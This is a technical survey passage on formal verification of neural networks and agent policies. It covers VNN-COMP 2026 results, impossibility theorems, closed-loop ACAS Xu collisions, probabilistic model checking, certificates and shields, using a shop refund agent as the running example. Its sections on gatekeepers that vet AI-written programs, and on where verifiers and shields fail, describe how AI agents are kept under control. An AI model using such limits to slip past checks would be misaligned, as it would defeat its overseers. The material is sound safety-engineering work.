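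The 2026 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) scored 13 tools, and its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. A year earlier there were seven tools and 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, tuning the relaxation's slopes α by gradient ascent and building the sign constraints from each split into the bounds. In 2026 it solved 3,164 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

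Almost a third of the questions behind the 94% come from one benchmark with very small networks. α,β-CROWN solved all of those, and without them its share is 91%. "Solved" includes refutations, which make up 1,182 of its 3,164 answers. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
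| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the contest, VGGNet16, is thus among those with no unsolved questions, while 77 remain unsolved for transformers with a two-thousandth of its parameters. The choice of questions explains part of this. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel vary, which can leave most ReLUs stable. The transformer benchmark excludes questions that a basic method could prove and those where a standard attack found a counterexample. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, shows directly that size is not the main obstacle. It rewrites a network to compute the same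 function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually reduces its accuracy. One such image classifier in the contest was right on 83.5% of its test images, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the test images that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct answer. The corresponding network for a larger permitted change of 8/255 was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%.

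These results offer little help with the shop's language model. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe contains a model that generates text. The transformers have two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of standard layer normalisation. The closest benchmark to the shop's problem is safeNLP, which includes a classifier that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The proof covers only a box around the lists for several rewordings of one sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside that box.

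### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers have bugs. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced 955 of them, and its developer reports a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof may lead someone to deploy an unsafe network. The published count combines the two, so it does not give the rate of false proofs.

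False proofs can also escape the count. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers look for a valid counterexample, and if nobody supplies one, the claimed proof stands. On the vision transformers, ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, although α,β-CROWN proved only 123 and ACT finished tenth overall. ACT got full marks because no tool found a counterexample. However, the benchmark excludes cases with easily found counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The score therefore does not confirm that the 200 proofs are genuine, though they may be.

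SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. The contest still credited it with 204 proved properties, including 115 on the ACAS Xu networks, because the answers happened to be right. NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a statistical method alongside their exact ones, so anyone who receives a certificate from such a tool should ask which method produced it.

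Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One translates logical formulas with known answers into networks. The other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where the usual search methods often miss them, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark. Rounding can also cause errors because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. The organisers now run every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, but acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may still fall on the other side of it on another machine.

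A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a smaller, independent program can check it. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the contest. It would be particularly useful for vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Its clean record on 3,108 answers is good evidence that those answers are correct, but the code may still contain bugs.

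### When the policy draws its action by chance

ACAS Xu always issues the advisory with the lowest score, so proving that an advisory never has the lowest score also proves that the system never issues it. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the usual safety properties do not fit a policy whose outputs are action probabilities. It describes a method by Corsi and colleagues (2021) that divides the input region until the output ranges no longer overlap within a piece, which establishes the ranking of the actions there. However, a policy that samples its actions may still choose the lowest-ranked one.

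The verifier can instead bound the probability. Under softmax at temperature 1, the probability of a bad action *b* with score *z*_b is

π(*b*) = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ − *z*_b)),

where the sum runs over the other actions. Each difference *z*ᵢ − *z*_b is a linear function of the network's outputs, so the methods above can find a number *d*ᵢ that it never falls below on the region. It follows that

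π(*b*) ≤ 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(*d*ᵢ)) for every input in the region.

Suppose the verifier examines the shop's small network on all unapproved orders above 100 euros and proves that "ask a question" always scores at least 6 points more than "pay", and "hand to a human" at least 7 points more. Then the probability of paying is at most 1/(1 + *e*⁶ + *e*⁷), or about 1 in 1,500. This is a bounded claim in the earlier sense, so it holds even if an attacker can choose any values inside the region.

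One in 1,500 is still too high for the shop. It allows an average of up to 6.7 forbidden payments per 10,000 such requests, while the target calculated earlier was about one per million. Both differences would have to be at least 13.1 to reach that target. Training might achieve this, but no finite difference makes the probability zero, so the verifier can show that the payment is rare but not that it is impossible.

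Ruling out "pay" entirely requires a different rule for choosing the action. If the policy chooses greedily, the verifier only has to prove that some other action always scores higher than "pay". If the policy samples from its two highest-scoring actions, the verifier has to prove that both of the others always score higher. Current tools can produce such proofs for a network this small, but the proofs cover only the region *X*. Guaranteeing safety over a whole run also requires showing that the agent never meets an input outside *X*, or that it behaves safely there too.

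If a proof fails on the whole region, a verifier may still measure how much of the region is safe. The method of Corsi and colleagues does this, and Kwiatkowska describes another that works backwards from the acceptable outputs to a set of inputs guaranteed to produce them. A result such as "the property holds on at least 99% of the region" helps an engineer find weak spots. However, the percentage refers to the region's volume, not to how often requests fall in the safe part, and an attacker will look for inputs in the other 1%.

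Kwiatkowska also discusses guarantees for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are uncertain and have a distribution derived from the training data. Such a guarantee limits the probability, over these weights, that some input in the region changes the decision. A 0.1% risk in that sense could mean that the whole network is faulty with probability 0.1%, in which case every crafted request might succeed. A 0.1% chance in the draw of an action applies separately to each request, so it calls for different precautions.

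Bounds on a single draw can also be used to bound a complete run, but this requires a model of the environment. Bacci and Parker (2022) do this in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using an MDP whose probabilities are known only to lie in intervals.

### What the impossibility results assume

Some limits would remain even if verifiers had no bugs and ran on much faster computers. For ReLU networks, the limit is time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether some input in a given set leads to an output in a given set, which is the search for a counterexample. This means that every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem with such certificates. Most computer scientists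 believe that no such method exists. For a network, the certificate can be the list of ReLUs that are switched on, because fixing that list leaves only a linear program to solve.

A translation from logic shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a formula with true-or-false variables can be satisfied. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The expression

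½ − ReLU(*x* − ½) − ReLU(½ − *x*)

is zero if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero forces a definite choice. It uses the same pair of opposed ReLUs as the first example. For a clause such as "*A* or *B* or not *C*", the term ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 if the choice violates the clause and 0 otherwise. An input that makes all these terms zero is a solution of the formula. A verifier that quickly settled every such network would therefore quickly settle every such formula.

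The construction needs only one hidden layer, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), a revised version of the same work, shows that the short certificates exist for all piecewise-linear activation functions. These certificates prove that a counterexample exists. No known type of short certificate can prove the absence of counterexamples for every safe network, so a written-out proof of safety can be enormous.

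This result applies to methods that must handle every network, including those built to be difficult, and it concerns how the time grows with network size. It does not imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 networks in the contest's logic benchmark, which were built from formulas with up to 100 variables. A verifier that may answer "unknown" after two minutes does not conflict with the theorem, but it leaves some true properties unproved.

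Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. In a language that can express any computation, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program has such a property, however long it runs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to a hypothetical general AI and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether it is aligned. It also concludes, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that any formal system used for this purpose will fail to prove some true safety claims or will prove false ones.

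The argument from Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and running time. A network with fixed weights and a fixed number of inputs stops after a fixed number of steps, so the theorem does not apply to it, and branch and bound can in principle decide its properties. An agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to meeting the assumption, but the shop can limit its memory and stop it after 50 tool calls. Even for unlimited programs, the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular ones or a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". Useful verifiers normally fail to prove some true claims, which is the milder of the two outcomes in the argument from Gödel.

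*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also notes that Rice's theorem does not cover *structural* properties, which concern a program's text, but sets them aside because safety is about behaviour. It dismisses them too quickly, because a structural property can guarantee a behavioural one. If the shop accepts only programs written in a language with no payment instruction and no way to call other software, none of those programs can make a payment.

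Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. The search could be replaced with any other computation, with the forbidden action performed only if that computation finishes. A rulebook that certified all the safe programs and no unsafe ones would therefore identify every computation that runs forever, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

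For a safety property, a rulebook can catch every unsafe program by running it until the violation happens, because a violation shows up in a finite trace. But no rulebook can clear every safe program. For the property "every customer eventually gets an answer", no rulebook can catch every violating program or clear every compliant one. Pérez-Acle also proves that any sound rulebook of *n* bits fails to clear some compliant program of roughly the same length, so a longer rulebook can clear more programs but never all the compliant ones.

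The theorem assumes deterministic programs without limits on time or memory, and a gatekeeper who wants to classify them all. Pérez-Acle stresses that it doesn't predict failures in deployed agents, and reports simulations on 2.2 million random programs in which the problem was not typical. This is less reassuring if an attacker can influence what the assistant writes, because difficult programs are easy to construct on purpose. With a limit of *T* steps, every question becomes decidable, but for some programs a checker that is always right needs about as long as running the program for *T* steps.

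A gatekeeper can also avoid deciding exactly which programs are safe. It can accept only programs in a checkable set that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it may reject safe programs that it isn't obliged to allow. Or it can let the program run and intercept each payment. The Goldbach program then causes no harm, whether or not the conjecture is true, and nobody has to predict what it will do.

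Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that would apply even to single decisions. Let *x* encode an input, the agent's output and a rule set, and let *P*(*x*) mean that the output obeys the rules. The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. Hasan considers any formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For large enough *n*, the theory proves no statement of the form

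*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

To see why, suppose the theory proved such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. A program could go through all proofs until it found one of these statements and then print the *x* in it. The length of this program grows only with the number of digits of *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n*. But the theory has proved that no program that short prints *x*.

Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This does not follow from the theorem, which rules out proving both that a case *x* is compliant and that *K*(*x*) > *n*. For large *n*, the second claim is unprovable even on its own, as Chaitin showed in 1974, and a safety verifier does not need to prove it. Suppose the rule is that one payment call may name at most 100 euros. A program can check this by reading the amount, even if the customer's message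 consists of a million random characters, so every compliant case has a proof, however high its complexity.

Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This design is sensible, but it contradicts the broad conclusion, because the program that checks the proofs is a fixed verifier. The check for the shop's limit is simple. Before each payment, the software adds the requested amount to the total already paid and looks for an approval if the sum exceeds 100 euros.

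## Verifying the policy together with its environment

Even if a verifier proves that the shop's small network never chooses "pay" for an amount above 100 euros without an approval, the network can still break the rule by making two payments of 60 euros on one refund request. Adding the total already paid to the network's inputs would close this gap. In general, though, each action changes the next input, and a property of single decisions does not account for this. Engineers call such a property *open-loop*. *Closed-loop* verification follows the whole cycle, in which the policy picks an action, the environment model gives the next state, and the policy picks again, until the run ends or a violation occurs.

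### The aircraft networks in closed loop

The 186 standard checks on the ACAS Xu networks are open-loop. One requires a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked instead whether the aircraft ever collide.

In the model, the two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. The controlled aircraft also keeps its speed, gets one advisory per second and immediately turns at 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The sensors are perfect. Coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation counts as a collision. These assumptions favour the system, because real pilots react late and real intruders turn, but a safe system should at least pass under ideal conditions.

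The search runs backwards from all the collision states, which are split into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, the program computes which states could have led there one second earlier under a given turn, and keeps those in which the networks would have ordered that turn. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain or it finds a state in which the aircraft are still out of range. In the first case, no run can reach the set. In the second, the program has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

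Bak and Tran round each state to a grid before it enters the networks. Only finitely many inputs are then possible, so the program can find out what the networks would order by running them on each input, whatever their size or architecture. A proof covers only the rounded system. Counterexamples aren't limited in this way, because the program replays them on the original networks. If the replay ends without a collision, the program makes the grid finer and tries again.

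For the full range of speeds, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the controlled aircraft was slow and the first advisory came too late. In a more worrying case, the system caused the collision. The intruder was behind, and the controlled aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system ordered it to turn back into that path.

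Many of the collisions involved a slow controlled aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe in this range by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks in control, at 964.1. To get the guarantee for the fast range, an operator could deploy the rounded system itself, usually with a small loss of performance. The guarantee would still assume ideal sensors and an intruder that never turns.

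Random testing would probably have missed the collision at 964.1 feet per second. For encounters in which the altitude difference was shrinking, Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations from random starts and got about seven collisions. The controlled aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those collisions, so an engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk. Earlier simulations by other researchers had put the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, but they included errors in sensing and control, so it was unclear whether these errors or the networks caused the near collisions. The closed-loop search shows that the networks can cause a collision even with perfect sensors.

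In this model, the networks and the aircraft are deterministic once the starting state is fixed, and the analysis takes the worst case over all starting states. The shop's agent samples its actions randomly, so a closed-loop analysis of it must also track probabilities.

### Computing the violation probability

*Probabilistic model checking* computes such probabilities for a finite model. The engineer first fixes the policy, which leaves a Markov chain, or an MDP if an opponent still makes some choices. The program builds this model from the initial state, adding every state the agent can reach with positive probability.

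The following model of a refund request has four states and illustrative probabilities. The order is worth 180 euros and has no approval.

```
OPEN        The customer chooses              ADVERSARIAL BRANCH
            +-- forge an approval       0.02 VIOLATION   0.98 CLOSED
            +-- ask about the terms     0.50 TALKING     0.50 CLOSED

TALKING     The agent draws an action         CHANCE BRANCH
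            +-- 0.06  pay 180 euros                      VIOLATION
            +-- 0.30  ask for a new description          OPEN
            +-- 0.64  hand the case to a human           CLOSED

VIOLATION and CLOSED end the run.
```

Let *x* be the maximal violation probability from OPEN and *y* the one from TALKING. They satisfy

*x* = max(0.02, 0.5 · *y*),  *y* = 0.06 + 0.3 · *x*.

*Value iteration* solves such equations by repetition. The program starts by giving VIOLATION the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round it recomputes every value from those of the previous round, taking the maximum wherever the opponent chooses. After *k* rounds, a state's value is the maximum probability of a violation within *k* steps.

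| Rounds | OPEN | TALKING | Customer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0600 | Forge an approval |
| 2 | 0.0300 | 0.0660 | Ask about the terms |
| 3 | 0.0330 | 0.0690 | Ask about the terms |
| 4 | 0.0345 | 0.0699 | Ask about the terms |
| No limit | 0.0353 | 0.0706 | Ask about the terms |

The forgery is the more dangerous message only if the run ends after one step. In a longer run, the customer does better by asking a question that can never trigger a payment itself. Checking each decision separately would therefore wrongly rank the forgery as more dangerous.

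The last row comes from solving *x* = 0.5 · (0.06 + 0.3*x*), which gives 0.03/0.85. Value iteration approaches this number from below but never reaches it. A program that stopped after three rounds and took 0.033 as final would wrongly certify that the probability is at most 0.034. A claim without a step limit therefore needs an upper bound on the probability.

Such a bound is easy to check once proposed. The check assigns 0.036 to OPEN, 0.071 to TALKING, 1 to VIOLATION and 0 to CLOSED. From OPEN, the next state's number averages 0.02 if the customer forges an approval and 0.0355 if the customer asks a question. From TALKING, it averages 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.036 = 0.0708. None of these averages exceeds the current state's number, which proves that the violation probability from OPEN is at most 0.036. The reason appears below, where the same test works for models with infinitely many states.

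### Probabilities that lie in intervals

The shop can only estimate the 0.06 in the example. A *robust MDP* replaces each uncertain probability with a range of possible values and assumes the worst ones. When the ranges are intervals, as they usually are, the model is called an *interval MDP*. In effect, the opponent now also chooses the probabilities, which must stay within their intervals and add up to one.

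Suppose that in TALKING the agent pays with a probability between 0.04 and 0.08, returns to OPEN with one between 0.2 and 0.4, and hands the case over with one between 0.5 and 0.7. To find the worst combination, the program gives every outcome its lower limit, which uses up 0.74. It then distributes the remaining 0.26 among the outcomes in order of danger. The payment rises to 0.08, the return to OPEN rises to 0.4, and the last 0.02 goes to the hand-over. The equation for OPEN becomes

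*x* = 0.5 · (0.08 + 0.4*x*),

so *x* = 0.05. The bound has risen from 3.5% to 5%, but it now holds for every combination of probabilities in the intervals. *Robust value iteration* repeats this distribution in every state and every round.

The opponent may choose different probabilities each time the run returns to a state. If the true probabilities are unknown but constant, this freedom can make the bound higher than necessary, but never too low. Intervals also help when the probabilities are known exactly but the program treats many different states as one, as often happens with neural policies.

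### Putting a neural policy into the model

A network is easiest to include in the verification when the environment has a manageable number of states. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) run the network on each reachable state and record the probability of every action. The model checker Storm then solves the resulting Markov chain. Because the method never analyses the network's weights, it works for networks of any size.

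The number of states limits this method. For a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the chain had 40,960 states and verification took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. The climber eventually collides with probability 1, because without a time limit even a rare fatal move happens eventually if its chance keeps recurring. An older shortcut follows only the likeliest action in each state. It is faster, with 8,192 states, but it gives a collision probability of 0 because it verifies a different policy. In another game, with two moving obstacles, both methods gave a collision probability of 0.84 within 100 steps. The shortcut's error can therefore range from negligible to total, and its output doesn't show how large the error is.

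Gross and Spieker require a policy that depends only on the current state. For the shop's language model, that state would have to contain the whole conversation, and there are too many possible conversations to list.

Listing the states is also impossible if they are continuous, as positions and speeds are. The program then has to group infinitely many states into finitely many *abstract states*. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker use boxes as the abstract states. Since the network may choose different actions in different parts of a box, branch and bound splits the box into parts with one action each. The abstract state doesn't specify where in the box the system is, so an opponent chooses the part. Applying the environment model to each whole part gives an MDP whose maximum violation probability is never below the real one.

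The tests used networks that balance a pole, with an invented fault that repeats each action with probability 0.2. Verifying seven steps required up to about 225,000 abstract states, and the slower of the two tasks took roughly 50 minutes.

This method needs a policy that always picks the same action in the same state. For policies that sample, Bacci and Parker (2022) use interval MDPs. An action's probability varies within a group of states, so an optimisation program bounds the network's scores over the group, and the softmax formula converts these bounds into a probability interval for each action. If an interval is wider than a chosen threshold, their method splits the group and computes the intervals again. In the table, which shows some of the results, "merged" means their method treated a new group as part of an earlier one that contained it, which saves work but loses precision.

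| Task | Steps | Shape of the groups | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes, merged | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons, merged | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes, merged, wide intervals | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons, narrower intervals | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
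| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Boxes, merged | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The bouncing ball fails if it stops bouncing. With octagons, the analysis proves that this cannot happen within 20 steps from the given starts, but with merged boxes it gives an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure for the same policy. A high bound may therefore reflect coarse grouping of states rather than a dangerous policy. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and the horizons were typically the longest for which the analysis finished within three hours. On the pendulum, it ran out of time with octagons or narrower intervals.

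A horizon of six or seven steps doesn't help if the violation can come later. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, remove the limit. Their policies always choose the same action in the same state, but the environment may contain both chance and adversarial branches. The state consists of integers within fixed ranges. They group states by *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions such as *x* + *y* ≤ 1, and two states belong to the same group if they agree on every predicate. The method repeats four steps:

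1. Begin with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from the rest.
2. Build an MDP of groups. It contains a transition between groups if at least one real state has that transition under the action the network chooses there.
3. Compute the maximal violation probability. If it is within the required limit, the policy is safe.
4. Otherwise, collect violating paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, and check whether the real system can follow them. If it can, the policy is unsafe. If the check fails, add predicates that separate the states the model had confused, and return to step 2.

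Probabilities make step 4 harder. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and the MDP of groups has two violating paths with a probability of 0.06 each. Both paths may be possible in the real system, but only from different start states, so no single start state has a 0.12 probability of violation. The new predicates then have to separate those start states.

The method always finishes in principle because the number of states is finite. In practice, Vinzent and colleagues limited it to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each of 32 cases. Each case paired a task (stacking blocks, sliding tiles or transporting packages) with a network that had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. In 16 cases, the program narrowed the worst-case violation probability to a range of at most 0.05. For one task with four blocks and the largest network, the range was 0.17 to 0.19 after about two hours. In ten other cases, including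 all four on transport, the final range was 0.1 to 1, which gives almost no information about the probability.

Ten of the 16 completed cases had a violation probability of at least 0.95, and the lowest upper bound in all 32 was 0.19. The experiments show that the method can identify bad policies and measure the risk of mediocre ones. However, no tested policy had a risk near the shop's target of one in a million, so how well the method certifies good policies remains open.

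General-purpose model checkers did much worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five such tools. Only Storm solved any of the 32 cases, and it solved one. Gross and Spieker's method also uses Storm and avoids this translation, but it requires listing all reachable states.

All these methods also need an environment model that a program can analyse. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks for learned agents offer only a simulator, which a program can run but not analyse. *PyDSMC* instead samples runs from the simulator, which gives statistical claims about the agent.

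### Certificates for runs of any length

The test that confirmed the bound of 0.036 in the refund example also works when the states are continuous and runs have no time limit. It requires a function *V* that gives every state a number and satisfies three conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever *V* is below 1, its expected value after the next step is no higher than its current value.

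*V* is called a *supermartingale certificate* because a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected value never rises. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of *V* at the start. If an opponent makes some of the choices, the third condition has to hold for every choice the opponent could make.

For example, suppose a robot in a corridor moves one metre forward or one metre back, each with probability ½. It stops for good if it reaches its charging dock at position 0, and it falls down a staircase if it reaches position 50. Let *V* be the robot's position divided by 50. *V* is never negative, it equals 1 at the staircase, and its average after one move equals its current value because the two directions cancel out. A robot that starts at position 1 has *V* = 0.02, so the probability that it ever falls is at most 2%, however long it keeps moving.

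To see why, suppose we track *V* along each run and freeze it once it reaches 1. Its expected value never rises, so it is still at most 0.02 after any number *n* of steps. Since *V* is 1 at the staircase and never negative elsewhere, the probability of a fall within *n* steps is no greater than this expected value. That probability is therefore at most 0.02 for every *n*, and so is the probability of ever falling.

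*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) uses a different scale. Its certificates are at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − *p*) in unsafe states, where *p* is the required probability of staying safe. For *p* = 0.98, the lower bound in unsafe states is 50, and dividing both bounds by 50 gives the corridor's values of 0.02 and 1.

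Nobody can write a suitable *V* by hand for most neural policies, so Chatterjee and colleagues train a second network to serve as the certificate. A *learner* adjusts this network to satisfy the conditions, and a *verifier* looks for states where it fails. The learner trains again on these counterexamples, and the loop continues until the verifier finds none or time runs out. The learner may never find a valid certificate, but this does not affect soundness, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier's last check.

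The certificate network ends in a function whose output is always positive, so the first condition holds automatically. To check the certificate's values at the start and in unsafe states, the verifier divides the state space into small cells and applies interval propagation to each. The condition on the expected value is harder to check because it has to hold at infinitely many states and involves an average over random disturbances.

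The verifier evaluates this condition only at the points of a grid, and demands a safety margin there. The margin depends on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function can change: if two inputs are a distance *d* apart, the outputs differ by at most *L* · *d*. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. At each relevant grid point *g*, the verifier checks that

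expected next value of *V* from *g* < *V*(*g*) − τ · *K*,  where *K* = *L*_V · (*L*_f · (*L*_π + 1) + 1).

Here *L*_V, *L*_f and *L*_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the environment and the policy. At a state within τ of *g*, *V* can be lower than at *g* by up to *L*_V · τ. The policy's action there can differ by up to *L*_π · τ, so the next state can differ by up to *L*_f · (*L*_π + 1) · τ, and the next value of *V* by up to *L*_V times that. The two errors in *V* total at most τ · *K*, which the margin covers. If *L*_V = 2, *L*_f = 1 and *L*_π = 3, then *K* is 10, so τ = 0.001 requires a margin of 0.01.

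There is no known formula for the average output of a neural network over random disturbances. The verifier therefore also divides the disturbances into cells, uses interval propagation to find an upper bound on *V* for each cell, and adds up these bounds, weighting each by the size of its cell.

The margin requires the certificate to fall by a fixed amount at every step, which a function that is never negative cannot do forever. The check therefore suits tasks with a goal, where a decrease is no longer required. The certificate proves more than safety, since it shows that with probability at least *p* the system reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state.

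High values of *p* are difficult for this method. To certify 99.9999%, *V* must rise from 1 at the start to 1,000,000 in the unsafe states. A function this steep has a large Lipschitz constant, so it needs either a large margin or a very fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use the logarithm of the certificate instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. They report consistently verifying probabilities as high as 99.9999%. This leaves a risk of one in a million, the same number as the shop's target for a single request, but the result applies to control systems whose equations and disturbances are known.

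The grid remains an obstacle when the state has many dimensions, because halving the distance between grid points multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. The certificate also depends on the environment model, since a change in the model can raise the expected next value. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how to reuse certificates after a system's dynamics change.

If *V* is 0 at the start, the violation probability is zero. When *V* is 0, its expected next value is also 0, and because *V* is never negative, the next value is 0 with probability one. The run therefore stays in states where *V* is 0. In a finite model, this is a worst-case guarantee. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so another component has to remove the dangerous ones. A shield does this by using an MDP to compute which actions to block.

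## Shields that block unsafe actions

A *shield* is a component that uses an environment model to block or replace actions that could lead to a violation. The methods so far compute how risky a finished policy is, whereas a shield limits what the policy can do without examining it. Researchers developed shields largely for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error and would otherwise have to try some harmful actions to find out that they are harmful.

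### Removing every state where an opponent can force a violation

The classical shield ignores all probabilities in the environment and treats every possible outcome as an opponent's choice. Its algorithm has four steps:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Go through the unmarked states. Mark a state if every action there has at least one possible outcome that an earlier pass (or step 1) marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.
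4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*. Suppose a robot moves on a small grid, one square north, south, east or west at a time. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. On ice, the robot may slide one square east instead of making the move it chose.

```
      1      2      3      4
A     .      .      .      .
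B     .      ice    ice    PIT
C     .      .      .      .
```

The pit is the only unsafe state. The first pass marks B3, because any move from there can become a slide into the pit. The second pass marks B2, because any move from there can become a slide to B3. The third pass marks nothing, since a robot on B1 can go north, south or west. The nine remaining squares have 36 moves in total, and the shield blocks seven of them: the move east from B1 and the six moves from rows A and C onto the ice or into the pit in the middle row. The robot can still reach A4 or C4 by going around. Stepping onto B2 does no immediate harm, but the ice can then carry the robot into the pit whatever it does.

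The run starts in the winning region, and every allowed action keeps it there, whatever chance or an opponent does. An allowed action always exists, because step 2 would otherwise have marked the state. The region contains no unsafe state, so the run never reaches one. This proof does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds for a trained network, one with random weights, or one that an attacker has taken over. It also holds for softmax policies, because the shield removes the dangerous actions from their support.

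*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2018 result that if the permitted violation probability is zero, the classical shield makes every policy safe and never changes a policy that was already safe. A policy that takes a blocked action has a positive probability of a violation, so it wasn't already safe.

The algorithm needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) uses this to build shields for agents that can't observe their exact state. Such a shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in and allows an action only if it is safe from all of them. Even the 12-square grid has 4,095 non-empty sets of squares, and each extra square roughly doubles the number. Carr and colleagues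 split a large model into parts and compute a shield for each, which lets them handle environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

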